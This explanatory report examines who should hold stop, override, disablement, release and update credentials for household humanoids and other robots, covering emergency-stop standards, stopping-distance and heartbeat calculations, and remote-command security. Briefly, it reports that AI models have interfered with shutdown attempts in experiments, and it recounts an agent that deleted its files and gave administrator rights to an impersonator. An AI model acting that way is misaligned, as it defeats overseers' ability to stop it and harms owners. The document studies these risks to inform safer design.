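# Who should hold override and shutdown credentials for robots and other physical AI systems

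## What it means to stop, override or disable a robot

Control over a deployed robot includes the power to halt it, take over its movements, lock it, let it run again and change its software. Most of these powers require a credential, which is a password, token, cryptographic key or physical key that makes the robot accept a command. Different people can hold different credentials, and nobody has settled who should hold which. In 2017, shortly after European lawmakers proposed mandatory kill switches for robots, the philosopher Patrick Lin told CNN that the switches were a "no-brainer", but it was unclear whether governments or owners would control them.

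Humanoid robots have since gone on sale to households. In *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, Ingold (2026) puts the price of the R1, a home-capable model from the Chinese company Unitree, at $4,900. The Californian company 1X plans to deliver its household humanoid, NEO, by December 2026, according to OODA Loop.

### Six separate powers

Suppose a humanoid of this kind is carrying a pan of hot oil across a kitchen when its arms begin to jerk. For scale, 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists a weight of 66 pounds and hands that can move at 8 metres per second. A babysitter with no account is standing beside the robot. The mother who bought it is at work, with the robot's app on her phone. An employee of the manufacturer can connect to the robot from another city.

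The babysitter needs an emergency stop, a control on or near the robot that immediately halts dangerous motion without a password. 1X's page lists voice, a phone app and remote piloting as ways to control its NEO robot. It doesn't mention a stop button, so it's unclear whether NEO has one. Mint's newspaper column *All alone with a robot* calls for a hardware switch that cuts power to movement and does not depend on Wi-Fi, the cloud or the robot responding to commands.

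The mother can send a remote stop, a halt command that travels over a network or radio link and works only while that link does. The Mint column describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration at the World Robot Conference 2026 in Beijing, fell on its back and kept thrashing until staff pinned it down to switch it off. An operator can also lose the handset, as ChinaTechNews reports in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026). Both accounts are brief and neither explains the fault, so they show that such failures happen but give little indication of how often.

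Cutting the power may also be the wrong thing to do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on AI-driven robots, points out that an immediate stop can itself be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone. This robot would spill the oil on the floor or on the babysitter. A stop should bring the robot to a safe state, which here might mean setting the pan down and crouching before the motors go slack. Engineers classify stops by how and when power is removed.

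Overriding a robot means taking over or redirecting its actions while it keeps running, for example by steering it to put the pan down. NEO's owner can pilot it from anywhere through the app and a virtual-reality device. Fortune (2025) reports that for chores such as cleaning the bathroom, the owner has to let a 1X employee in a headset operate the robot's body and look through its cameras. Override can do more good and more harm than a stop, because whoever has it can make the robot do anything its body is capable of. The survey assigns fast hazards of contact, balance and collision to automatic protection inside the robot, because people react too late, and keeps human control for ambiguous cases and for choosing how to recover.

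Disablement means locking a robot so that nobody can use it until someone unlocks it. Boston Dynamics reserves this power by contract for Spot, its four-legged industrial robot. Under the *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020, version dated December 2025), the company may disable "some or all Product functionality" if a customer uses Spot as a weapon, to intimidate a person or animal, for an illegal purpose, or in an unstructured way in a home. As that wording implies, disablement can be partial. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Chinese ethics standard for humanoids that would require a one-click switch to turn off the robot's emotional functions.

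Release is permission for a stopped robot to move again. The survey would grant it only after someone has resolved the original problem and renewed the robot's authority to act. A good rule for stopping a robot can therefore be unsuitable for release. The babysitter, for example, is a poor choice to release the robot because she can see that the arms are jerking but cannot tell a failing motor from a bad software version. If she resets the button, the arms may jerk again.

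The last power is the software update, which changes how the robot behaves from then on. 1X says that NEO will gain abilities with every update, according to The Robot Report. Terms on updates vary a good deal. Under Neato Robotics' *End-User License Agreement*, the user of a robot vacuum consents to automatic updates, whereas Boston Dynamics' *Orbit Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2024) let the company update its Orbit software to fix a high-severity bug or vulnerability. Whoever controls updates can quietly gain the other powers, because new software can raise a speed limit, add a remote login or change what happens after a stop command. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls for an impact analysis before any safety-relevant change, including a new policy on who may command the robot.

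### Ability, credential and authority

Saying that someone "can" stop a robot may mean that the robot has a mechanism to carry out the command (technical ability), that the person has the password or key that triggers it (credential), or that a law or contract entitles the person to give the command (authority). In ordinary use all three are true at once, so people don't notice the difference.

A person can own a robot without having the right to run its software. Boston Dynamics transfers title to the hardware on delivery but only licenses the software, and the licence is non-transferable. As worded, those terms would leave the buyer of a second-hand Spot with no right to run its software unless the company granted a new licence. The mother in the kitchen would have a similar problem in practice if her former husband had set up the account and kept the password, because the robot would reject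 her commands even though she had the authority to give them.

A manufacturer may be able to operate a robot without having the right to. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, 1X staff operate NEO remotely only when the owner requests it, and the owner can end a session at any time. This policy limits what staff are allowed to do, but it does not show whether they could connect without permission. An employee acting alone cannot get in if the robot's own software blocks the connection until the owner approves it, but still has a working login if the only block is a rule in a staff handbook.

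Other people have the authority to stop a robot, and probably the mechanism, but still cannot do it. In March 2026 a dancing humanoid at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, swept tableware and food off a table. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes an employee holding the robot with one hand while she searched her phone, apparently for its controls. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* cites NBC News's technology analyst, who said that the robot should have had an emergency stop and that the staff did not seem to know how to use it. Haidilao denies that the robot malfunctioned and says that staff had moved it closer to the table at a guest's request. Even if that is right, three waiters had to drag the robot away by a strap while it was still moving.

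Machines can also accept commands from people who have no authority. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, recounts a case in which a software agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator rights to a stranger who had merely changed his display name to match the owner's. A robot that took voice commands from anyone claiming to be its owner would have the same defect. Letting anyone trigger a stop is tolerable because a stop does so little, but that reasoning does not extend to handing over administrator rights.

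### The possible holders

A holder is any person or body that can use a given credential. Eight kinds recur.

The bystander is near the robot and has no account. Perez gives the example of an AI agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child who has no login and does not understand the system. The household user lives with the robot and may have a limited login. The owner is the person or organization the robot belongs to, and may not be the one using it. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), for example, offer NEO for purchase or by monthly subscription, and they bar resale. The operator runs the robot day to day, as the restaurant did in Cupertino.

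The manufacturer is further from the robot and may hold credentials for a whole fleet, meaning all the robots that one control service can command. The cloud services or AI model often come from a different company, such as Intrinsic, which sells software for industrial robots. A regulator may have legal power over the machine without holding a credential for it. In the United States, Ingold finds, the consumer-safety, trade and workplace agencies each have only partial jurisdiction over home robots. He also finds it unclear whether the hardware maker, the model developer, the integrator or the owner would be liable for an injury, so the company or person with the best credential may not be liable for failing to use it.

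Emergency services are usually the last to arrive. A firefighter who finds a humanoid blocking a stairwell needs a way to halt it immediately, without having to ask for a password. Police have been interested in remote shutdown for longer. CNN reported that documents revealed in 2014 showed a European police technology network proposing a device that would let officers switch off a fleeing driver's car remotely. By 2017, an EU source said that nobody was developing it.

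### Threats and aims

A division of powers that works well when the robot breaks down may fail badly when a thief has it, or a government wants it stopped. Each arrangement has to face nine threats:

- Malfunction, as in the kitchen.
- Misuse by the owner. An owner who turns a robot on a neighbour will not press the stop, and the Spot terms exist partly for this case.
- Theft. A year after Apple put kill switches in its phones, according to CNN, iPhone theft had fallen by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. Before-and-after figures cannot show how much of the fall the switches caused.
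- Outside intrusion. Perez cites Triton, malware that investigators found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Its authors had built it to reprogram the very controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down safely.
- A dishonest insider. BGR notes that a remote operator sees through NEO's cameras and hears what it hears, so an employee with a valid login could spy on a family without breaking in.
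- State pressure. In June 2026, Perez recounts, the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone until it restored access in stages, ending on July 1. A robot that depended on either model would have lost it too.
- Lost credentials, through a forgotten password, a broken phone or a death in the family.
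- Network failure.
- The manufacturer's closure, which may take the login servers and the update service with it.

Researchers understand robot malfunctions much better than stolen logins. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards.

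An arrangement for holding override and shutdown credentials should serve three aims that conflict with one another. Safety means that the robot does not injure anyone by how it moves or how it stops. Access means that people entitled to use or command the robot can do so when they need to. Resilience means that control survives the failure, capture or disappearance of any one part, such as a password, a network or a company.

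Safety and access conflict over when to release a robot that has been stopped after an accident. Keeping it locked until a technician has inspected it prevents it from repeating the accident in the meantime, but a disabled person who relies on it to fetch medicine must manage without it. Giving more people logins improves access but weakens resilience. NEO's remote piloting lets an owner help from another continent, but anyone who obtains the owner's login may gain the same control, and each relative's separate login is another that could be stolen.

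Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* clearly shows the conflict between safety and resilience. The customer must let the robot equipment contact Intrinsic's servers at least once a month, partly so that Intrinsic can check that the software is up to date. Current software is good for safety, but if the equipment misses its check-in, Intrinsic may suspend its services or they may stop working. A long network outage could therefore idle a working machine.

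### Perez's four questions about any stop

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a matter of hardware. He breaks every stop into four parts. Technical affordances cover what can be interrupted, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may interrupt it, under what conditions and against whose objection. Epistemic triggers cover what evidence is enough to justify interrupting. Epistemic standing covers whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting the stop.

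The escalator is his simplest case. A button halts the steps, anyone present may press it in an emergency, the danger is in plain view, and no expertise is needed. Good answers to all four questions make a stop possible, but they don't ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. Professionals hesitate too. Pilots break off only about 3% of the unstable landing approaches that they are required to abandon.

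At a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the process down in a fixed order and at thresholds engineers set beforehand. Perez allows that real machines can mix his types, and the humanoid with the pan does. Its danger is as visible as the escalator's, but its shutdown is closer to the plant's. The babysitter knows enough to demand a stop but not to choose the sequence, so the designer has to make the button run the right sequence automatically.

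Perez wrote mainly about AI agents that act across many computers, and part of his argument applies poorly to a single robot. He reasons that conventional measures, such as revoking a credential or cutting a connection, will stop the program that turns a model's output into action, whatever the model produces. In a robot, those measures could stop the planning software while the body was still holding the oil. This difference is consistent with his finding that physical harms mostly lacked a technical means of stopping them, while other harms mostly lacked a legal one.

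His questions are also mainly about interruption, and the other powers need separate answers. A robot's jerking arms are enough evidence for an emergency stop, and a babysitter's report of them should suffice. Disabling every robot of the same model requires evidence from many machines. The manufacturer may be the only one with that evidence, and it may have commercial reasons to interpret it in the robots' favor. The decision to release a robot should depend on the knowledge of whoever can find out why its arms jerked.

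## Stop controls that anyone nearby can use

Factories already have the kind of control that the babysitter needs: a red button on a yellow background that anyone within reach can use. The rules for it come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off. The function must work at all times and override every other command to the machine. The designer must also make it safe enough that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the button. This last rule is the hardest to meet for a humanoid carrying hot oil.

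### From the button press to the safe state

Suppose the kitchen robot has such a button between its shoulder blades. When the babysitter presses it, it pushes two electrical contacts apart, which stops the current in a safety circuit. A small safety controller, separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements, responds by braking the motors, cutting their power, or doing both in turn. The button stays down, and no start command takes effect until someone resets the button by hand.

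Leuze's *E-Stop*, a design guide from a maker of safety sensors, specifies contacts that open by force when someone presses the button, so a weak spring cannot hold them shut. Because current runs through the circuit in normal operation, a broken wire also halts the robot, and somebody finds the fault. If the button had to send a signal instead, a broken wire would disable it, and nobody would know until they needed the button.

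Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Applied to the robot with the pan, they work out as follows:

| Category | What happens to the power | Suitable for an emergency stop? | The robot with the pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off at once | Yes | The joints go slack and the robot collapses, unless brakes hold them |
| 1 | It stays on until the robot has stopped, then goes off | Yes | The robot sets the pan down, crouches and then goes slack |
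| 2 | It stays on after the robot has stopped | No | The robot stands still and keeps balancing |

Leuze lists only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops and treats category 2 as a separate control function. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, describes using category 2 to stop a robot arm when a worker walks into its area. The arm holds its position under power while sensors check for any movement, and it may resume by itself once the worker has left. Production restarts faster and the electrical parts wear less. In an emergency, though, the motors would still have enough energy to hurt someone if the fault returned.

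Cutting the power does not always stop a machine from moving. Leuze gives the example of a part that travels up and down without a brake. Shutting off its compressed air lets it fall onto whatever is underneath.

The safety circuit should not depend on the robot's main software, because that software may be what is making the arms jerk. If the button only sent a message to the planning program, it would work only if that program were working properly, and the program is most likely to have crashed when someone needs the button. Separation also limits the damage a faulty or malicious update can do, provided that updates to the main software cannot reach the safety controller. In experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, which is another reason to keep the safety circuit independent.

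The robot also should not wait for its AI model to detect the danger. Perez cites tests published in 2025 of models acting as assistants in physical settings. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recognized the danger in 13.4% of unsafe situations. Newer models may do much better, but they would have to improve enormously before a designer could leave out the stop button.

### How far the robot travels before it stops

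The distance a robot covers after someone tries to stop it depends on its speed *v*, the delay *t* before braking begins and the deceleration *a*. During the delay the robot covers *vt*. It then slows evenly to zero, averaging half its original speed for a time of *v/a*, which adds *v²/2a*. The total is:

d = vt + v²/2a

A robot that walks at 1.5 m/s, a brisk human pace, and brakes at 3 m/s² travels 0.375 m while braking. If the stop acts 0.2 seconds after the press, the robot travels another 0.3 m and halts after about 0.68 m. If an employee watching through a camera needs 5 seconds to notice the problem, decide and send the command, the robot travels 7.5 m before braking and about 7.9 m in total, which is longer than most kitchens. Better brakes cannot make up for a slow command, because doubling their strength would shorten that distance by less than 0.2 m.

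This comparison understates the button's delay, because the 0.2 seconds begin only when someone presses it. Leuze cites a European standard for packaging machines under which nobody should have to walk more than 5 m to reach a button. At 1.5 m/s that walk takes 3.3 seconds, and the robot would have travelled about 5.7 m by the time it stopped. A button on the robot's body is as close as the danger, but the babysitter would have to reach past the arms and the oil to press it. She would be better off with a second button on the wall or in her pocket. ISO 13850 has rules for portable controls, including wireless ones, but a wireless button works only while its radio link does.

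Slowing the robot helps more than either. When a worker has to stand close to an industrial robot to program it, OSHA limits the robot to 250 mm per second. At that speed, a robot travels about 6 cm with the 0.2-second delay and 1.3 m with the 5-second delay.

Arms are harder to stop in time than legs. NEO's hands have a top speed of 8 m/s, at which a hand would travel 1.6 m in the first 0.2 seconds and land a blow before the button had any effect. ISO 13850 lets designers use the emergency stop only to supplement other protection. Speed limits and sensors have to prevent the first blow, though the button can still prevent a second. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint on supervising autonomous robots, proposes that a collision, excessive force or a sudden move into a forbidden area should trigger the stop automatically, whatever the robot's other safety scores.

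### Why a legged robot can fall when the power goes

An industrial arm bolted to the floor can lose power and stay where it is, as long as its brakes hold. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay balanced, so a category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to them, can make it fall.

A simple model shows how quickly the robot would fall after a stop. It treats the robot as a rigid body with its centre of mass at height *h* above its ankles. If the robot starts with a small lean θ₀, its lean after *t* seconds is roughly θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h)), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². With *h* at 0.8 m, a lean of 1 degree grows to about 17 degrees in one second, and the robot hits the floor soon afterwards. A real humanoid would probably fall sooner because its knees would fold. If a robot as heavy as NEO fell onto a small child, it could do more harm than the fault that prompted the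 stop.

A Category 1 stop gives the robot time to crouch before its power is cut. But crouching takes working motors, sensors and balance software, and any of these may be what has failed. The rule that a stop should not depend on the main software therefore conflicts with the rule that it should not create a new danger.

A second, simpler controller could run the crouch, and the safety circuit could cut the power after a fixed time, whether or not the crouch has finished. The robot would then fall only if the crouch failed. The time limit is still hard to choose, because a longer limit gives faulty arms more time to flail. A robot already on the ground, like the one that kept thrashing on its back in Beijing, cannot fall, so it should lose power at once.

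ISO has not yet published a standard for this problem. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and requires an emergency stop. But according to MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1 link to new work item proposal*, a notice from a British manufacturing trade body, it does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around. Two other standards don't cover a humanoid in a warehouse either. The one for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance themselves, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial sites.

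The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is supposed to fill that gap. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. ISO's catalogue entry for the standard, *Robotics*, still listed it as a draft under committee review in June 2026. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard.

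The standard will not cover homes even when it is finished, because its scope is limited to industrial environments. DIN's description also excludes inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids. Household robots come under ISO 13482, which was published in 2014. A draft of its replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), finished public comment in November 2024, but the replacement was still unpublished in April 2026. Another working group is at a much earlier stage with ISO's *Robotics* 25874, a draft of safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. Companies are already selling humanoids to families, though the standards bodies have not yet agreed on how a balancing robot should stop.

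### What European law requires

European law will apply to some of these machines sooner. The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, according to AIplusInfo's *Introduction to Robot Safety Standards*, and creates a high-risk category for safety functions that rely on AI. It keeps the directive's rule that a machine must have an emergency stop unless one would not reduce the risk. A manufacturer could argue that this exception covers a humanoid that might fall when someone presses the stop button, although a well-designed category 1 stop would weaken the argument.

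Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the start of the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The requirement would not apply to a home robot that the Act does not class as high-risk.

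Article 14 gives the stop control to whoever has the job of oversight, who may be in another city, and not to the babysitter. Perez also criticizes the Act for leaving open when someone may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is accountable if nobody acts in time. A company could comply with Article 14 by putting a button on an employee's screen, which for a moving robot would mean the 5-second delay. The Machinery Regulation is closer to what a bystander needs because its rule concerns a device on the machine.

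### Should anyone be allowed to press the button?

An escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston, had a stop button that required no password, but it did not save Steven McCluskey, a 40-year-old carpenter with two children. He fell at the foot of the escalator on February 27, 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed him and that two of them briefly tried to help. By the time a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21 a.m., McCluskey had no pulse.

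Nobody knows what the riders were thinking. Perez cites research on security-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine of ten public conflicts, so indifference is not the usual response. However, a fight is easier to recognize than a man lying at the bottom of an escalator. The two people who pulled at him were evidently willing to act, but they may not have noticed the button or known they were allowed to use it. After the death, the transit authority told the public that anyone could press the red "STOP" button at the top and bottom of each escalator, according to The Nightly's *Escalator accident*.

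The same escalator caught a woman's clothing on July 31. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that this time another rider pressed the stop button, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. Perez notes that the authority had run a campaign about the buttons between the two incidents, and that the escalator was stopped within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), the person who pressed the button was directly ahead of her, and someone that close might have reacted without it.

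Bystanders have more trouble deciding when to press the stop button on a humanoid than on an escalator. They know what an escalator is supposed to do, but may not be able to tell whether a robot waving its arms is broken or dancing. The button therefore has to be easy to find and recognize on every model. Leuze's guide calls for the same red and yellow everywhere, with no text. If each manufacturer puts the control in a different place, or hides it to preserve the robot's appearance, visitors will have to search for it while the robot is moving.

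One argument against letting anyone press a stop button is that some people will misuse it. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The fear had some basis, since one British rail operator recorded 219 deliberate activations of its alarms in one year. A teenager could strand a delivery robot in the middle of a crossing, a burglar could stop a security robot, and an angry relative could halt a robot that was lifting a disabled person out of bed. It may also be impossible to find out who pressed the button, since everyone has access to it.

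Requiring a password would deter some of these people, but it would also keep the babysitter, the visiting child and the firefighter from using the button. Even if an authorized user needed only 5 seconds to log in, the walking robot in the earlier calculation would travel another 7.5 m in that time. A needless stop usually wastes some time, whereas a late one can permanently injure someone. This difference is a strong reason to let anyone use the button, as long as the designer has kept the harm from a needless stop small.

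A raised collar around the button prevents people from knocking it by accident. Fines can discourage pranks, as they do on London's railways, but only if somebody identifies the culprit. Escalators have a gentler stop for ordinary use, which brings the steps to rest over about five feet so that riders keep their footing. The button should affect only the robot in front of the person pressing it, or the machines they can see. Otherwise, a malicious visitor to a hospital could halt every robot in the building.

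Eide and Holt similarly argue that automatic detectors that often give false alarms should trigger only responses that cause little disruption. People will sometimes press a public stop button when nothing is wrong, so the same reasoning favors a stop that is gentle and quick to recover from.

A robot lifting a person out of bed is the hardest case, because one needless stop could drop them. British trains offer a partial model. If a passenger pulls the alarm while the train is at a platform, the brakes come on. Between stations, the alarm goes to the driver, who may carry on to the next platform so that people can get out safely. A robot could likewise finish lowering the person before it stopped, with its safety controller supervising the movement.

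But delaying a stop can also be dangerous. Perez recounts that when smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. A robot that takes three seconds to put down a pan should light up or make a sound as soon as someone presses the button. Otherwise the babysitter may assume the button is broken and grab the robot's arm.

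### Starting the robot again

Starting a robot should require more permission than stopping it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the accident. Under ISO 13850, someone resets the stop button by hand, but the machine must not move until it receives a separate start command. A manufacturer can therefore let anyone reset the button and still require a login to start the robot.

The person restarting the robot usually has time to log in because the danger is no longer growing, but not if the stopped robot is pinning someone against a wall. ISO requires that an emergency stop not interfere with functions that free trapped people. A humanoid needs a similar function, such as a lever that releases the brakes so that a bystander can push the arm away. Using it should not require a password, because it does not restore the robot's power to move.

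Strict rules for restarting also make pranks worse. If only the manufacturer's technician can restart the robot, a teenager who presses the button for fun can leave a disabled person without help for days. Who may restart the robot should depend on what happened. After a press with no injury and no sign of a fault, a household user who has looked at the robot should be able to restart it with an ordinary login. After a collision, a fall or uncontrolled movement, the robot should stay off until someone who can find the cause has examined it. The robot's own report that it is working properly is poor evidence in such a case, since the software that produced the report may be at fault.

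Perez surveyed forty instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specifies when a system may run again. Until regulators fill that gap, manufacturers will mostly decide who can restart a robot. A company that requires its own approval after every stop can keep a customer's robot switched off, even when a bystander pressed the button by mistake.

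## Remote stop commands and lost connections

A mother who is at work when her robot starts jerking its arms in the kitchen cannot press its emergency stop button. She can only send a stop command, which has to pass through her phone, a mobile network, the manufacturer's servers, the home router and the robot's own computers. A fault in any of them can delay or lose the command. A remote stop is therefore a poor substitute for a button when someone is in danger, but it may be the only stop available when nobody is near the robot.

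### From the login to the brakes

First, the mother logs in, and the service verifies her password and perhaps a code or fingerprint. A physical button needs no password because only someone in the room can press it, but without a login check on remote stops, a stranger could halt the robot from another country, or halt thousands of robots at once. To save time, the app can keep her logged in for stops, but it should ask for the password again before remote piloting.

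The service then checks what her account is permitted to do with this particular robot. A babysitter's guest login might allow only a stop. Without this check, any valid login could issue any command, and a customer might be able to command a neighbour's robot by changing the serial number in the request. The service could also require several people to approve a command to a whole fleet.

The service then writes a short message that names the robot and the command, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If anyone alters the message on the way, the check fails, so an intruder on the home Wi-Fi cannot turn a "stop" into a "release". But anyone who steals the service's secret key can sign commands that the robot will accept as genuine.

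A signed message also stays valid if someone records it, so an intruder could copy the release command that the mother sent on Monday and send it again on Tuesday, after the robot has hit someone and stopped. To block this replay, the service numbers its messages, and the robot rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted. The robot has to keep that number in memory that survives a restart, or the intruder could restart it and replay old messages. Numbering doesn't catch a new message that someone intercepts and delivers late, so each message also needs an expiry time. A command to step forward may be safe when the mother sends it but dangerous ten seconds later, when a child has walked in.

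A robot should carry out a remote stop command locally. If it is carrying a pan of oil, for example, its safety controller should verify the message, then put the pan down, lower the body and cut the power without further instructions. If a remote server directed each movement, losing the connection partway through would leave the robot bent over, still holding the oil. *Design and Development of a Wireless Emergency Start and Stop System* (García, Barber and Salichs, 2014) describes a radio stop for robots that works in parallel with, and independently of, the main control system, as a wired stop button should.

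The mother then needs confirmation that the robot has stopped, not just that it received the command. The robot should send this confirmation when its sensors show that its joints have stopped moving. If the app shows only that it sent the command, she may put her phone away while the arms are still swinging. If no reply comes, she cannot tell whether the stop failed or the reply was lost. The app should keep sending the command until it gets an answer, because repeating it does no harm.

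Finally, the robot and the service each log the command, the credential used to send it and what the robot did. Without a log, nobody could later tell a malfunction from misuse by an employee, and the owner would not know which credential to cancel. The robot should brake first and write the log entry afterwards, so a full disk cannot delay the stop.

### Revoking a credential while the robot is offline

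Suppose a cleaner's phone can command a family's robot directly over Bluetooth, so that she can use the robot when the internet is down. The family then dismisses her and cancels her access. The robot receives the revocation within seconds if it is online, but otherwise it keeps accepting commands from her phone until the connection returns.

The usual remedy is to issue credentials that expire unless the service renews them. With a 24-hour credential, a dismissed cleaner loses access within a day even if the robot never reconnects. However, the same rule would lock out the whole family after a day without internet. A shorter lifetime would cut off the cleaner sooner, but it would also lock out the family sooner during an outage. Expiry also depends on the robot's clock, so someone who can set the clock back can revive an old credential.

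A designer can reduce this conflict by setting different expiry times for each permission. Permission to pilot the robot might last an hour, and permission to stop it a year, since a former cleaner who can still stop the robot is only a nuisance. The mother's phone can also deliver the revocation, by downloading a signed notice from the service while she is at work and passing it to the robot over Bluetooth when she gets home.

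None of this helps much with a stolen robot, because the robot never receives the lock command if the thief keeps it off every network. A compulsory monthly check-in, like Intrinsic's, could eventually lock it, but could also lock the robots of owners who have a long outage.

### How many missed signals should stop a robot

If a stop command is lost in transit, the robot can't detect the loss and keeps operating. A heartbeat addresses this by having the control service send a regular message to the robot, which carries out a preset fallback when the messages stop. Emergency-stop circuits use a constant current in the same way, so a broken wire halts the machine.

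The person holding the remote control also needs to know when the link is lost. Otherwise, a supervisor could be carrying a disconnected remote, believing it could stop the robot. García and colleagues built a system that connects a robot to many remote controls held by different users, and they require the robot to detect whether any of them has lost its connection.

If a server sends the heartbeat automatically, it will continue even after the employee who is supposed to be watching has fallen asleep, so it doesn't show that anyone is supervising. The heartbeat also needs a signature and a number, like any other message. Otherwise, an intruder could imitate it and cut the real link without triggering the fallback.

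The designer has to choose how many missed signals should count as a lost link. Suppose the service sends *n* signals a day, each has a chance *p* of getting lost, and the robot stops after *k* misses in a row. If the losses are independent of one another, the number of false stops per day is roughly:

false stops = n × pᵏ

Ten signals a second make 864,000 a day. If each signal has a 1% chance of being lost and the robot stops after three misses in a row, it halts falsely about 0.9 times a day. If it waits for five misses, the rate drops to about 0.00009 a day, or once in 32 years. The longer wait adds 0.2 seconds in which nobody can reach the robot, and at a brisk walking pace it travels 30 cm in that time. On these figures, almost any designer would choose five.

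Real losses come in bursts, though. A robot that walks behind a steel refrigerator, rides in a lift or passes from one Wi-Fi access point to another loses many signals together, and a router that restarts loses all of them for a minute or more. Let *q* be the chance that the signal after a lost one also gets lost. The estimate becomes:

false stops = n × p(1 − q) × qᵏ⁻¹

The term p(1 − q) is the share of signals at which a new run of losses begins, and the last term is the chance that the run lasts *k* signals. When *q* equals *p*, the losses are independent and the formula gives nearly the same answer as before. The table compares that case with one where *q* is 50% and the average loss is still 1%.

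| Misses before a stop | Time without contact | Distance at 1.5 m/s | False stops a day, independent losses | False stops a day, losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 s | 0.45 m | 0.9 | 1,080 |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 0.75 m | 0.00009 | 270 |
| 13 | 1.3 s | 1.95 m | practically none | about 1 |

Waiting for five misses instead of three now cuts false stops by a factor of four, not ten thousand. The robot must travel almost 2 metres without contact to get back to one false stop a day. The 50% is only an illustration, and a real building could be better or worse. A manufacturer can't tell from the average loss rate how long the gaps last, so it has to measure them in the places where people will use the robot.

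A staged response avoids much of the problem. The robot could slow down after three missed heartbeats, which disrupts its work little if the signal returns, and start its full fallback only after a second or two. The heartbeat also means that radio jamming causes the robot to stop, whereas without a heartbeat it would block the stop command. Stopping is usually the lesser harm, provided that it is safe where the robot is.

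### What the robot should do without a link

Halting in place is the simplest fallback for a robot's software to carry out, and it suits a vacuum cleaner or a slow cart in an empty aisle. It is a bad choice when the robot is on a road, in a stairwell that firefighters need, or holding a person.

The robot can also move to a safe place before it stops, such as a corner of the kitchen or the shoulder of a road. This requires working sensors, a map and onboard software that can plan the route. It also means the robot moves for longer while nobody can intervene remotely, which is a risk if the link failed because the robot's own computer is failing.

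The third possibility is for the robot to continue within limits. It either finishes its current job at reduced speed and accepts no new ones, or carries on with a short list of harmless tasks. This is the best fallback for a disabled person who needs medicine brought to her during an internet outage. But a remote stop command cannot reach the robot while it is disconnected, so the stop button on its body and its automatic speed and force limits must be enough on their own.

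For the robot with the pan, a sensible fallback would combine these. It would set the oil down, step out of the doorway and crouch, but it would skip the walk if its sensors disagreed about where it was. The designer has to settle this sequence in advance because nobody can advise the robot while the link is down. When the link returns, the robot should discard any commands that piled up during the outage, and it should not start walking again without warning while someone is stepping over it.

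If a fleet's fallback is to halt every robot that loses contact with the control service, anyone who can interrupt that service can stop the fleet without holding a credential. An accidental outage can also stop it.

### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of March 31, 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began to stop in the middle of traffic in Wuhan, China. Zhang (2026) reports in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* that calls to the police hotline began at about 8:57 p.m. Videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

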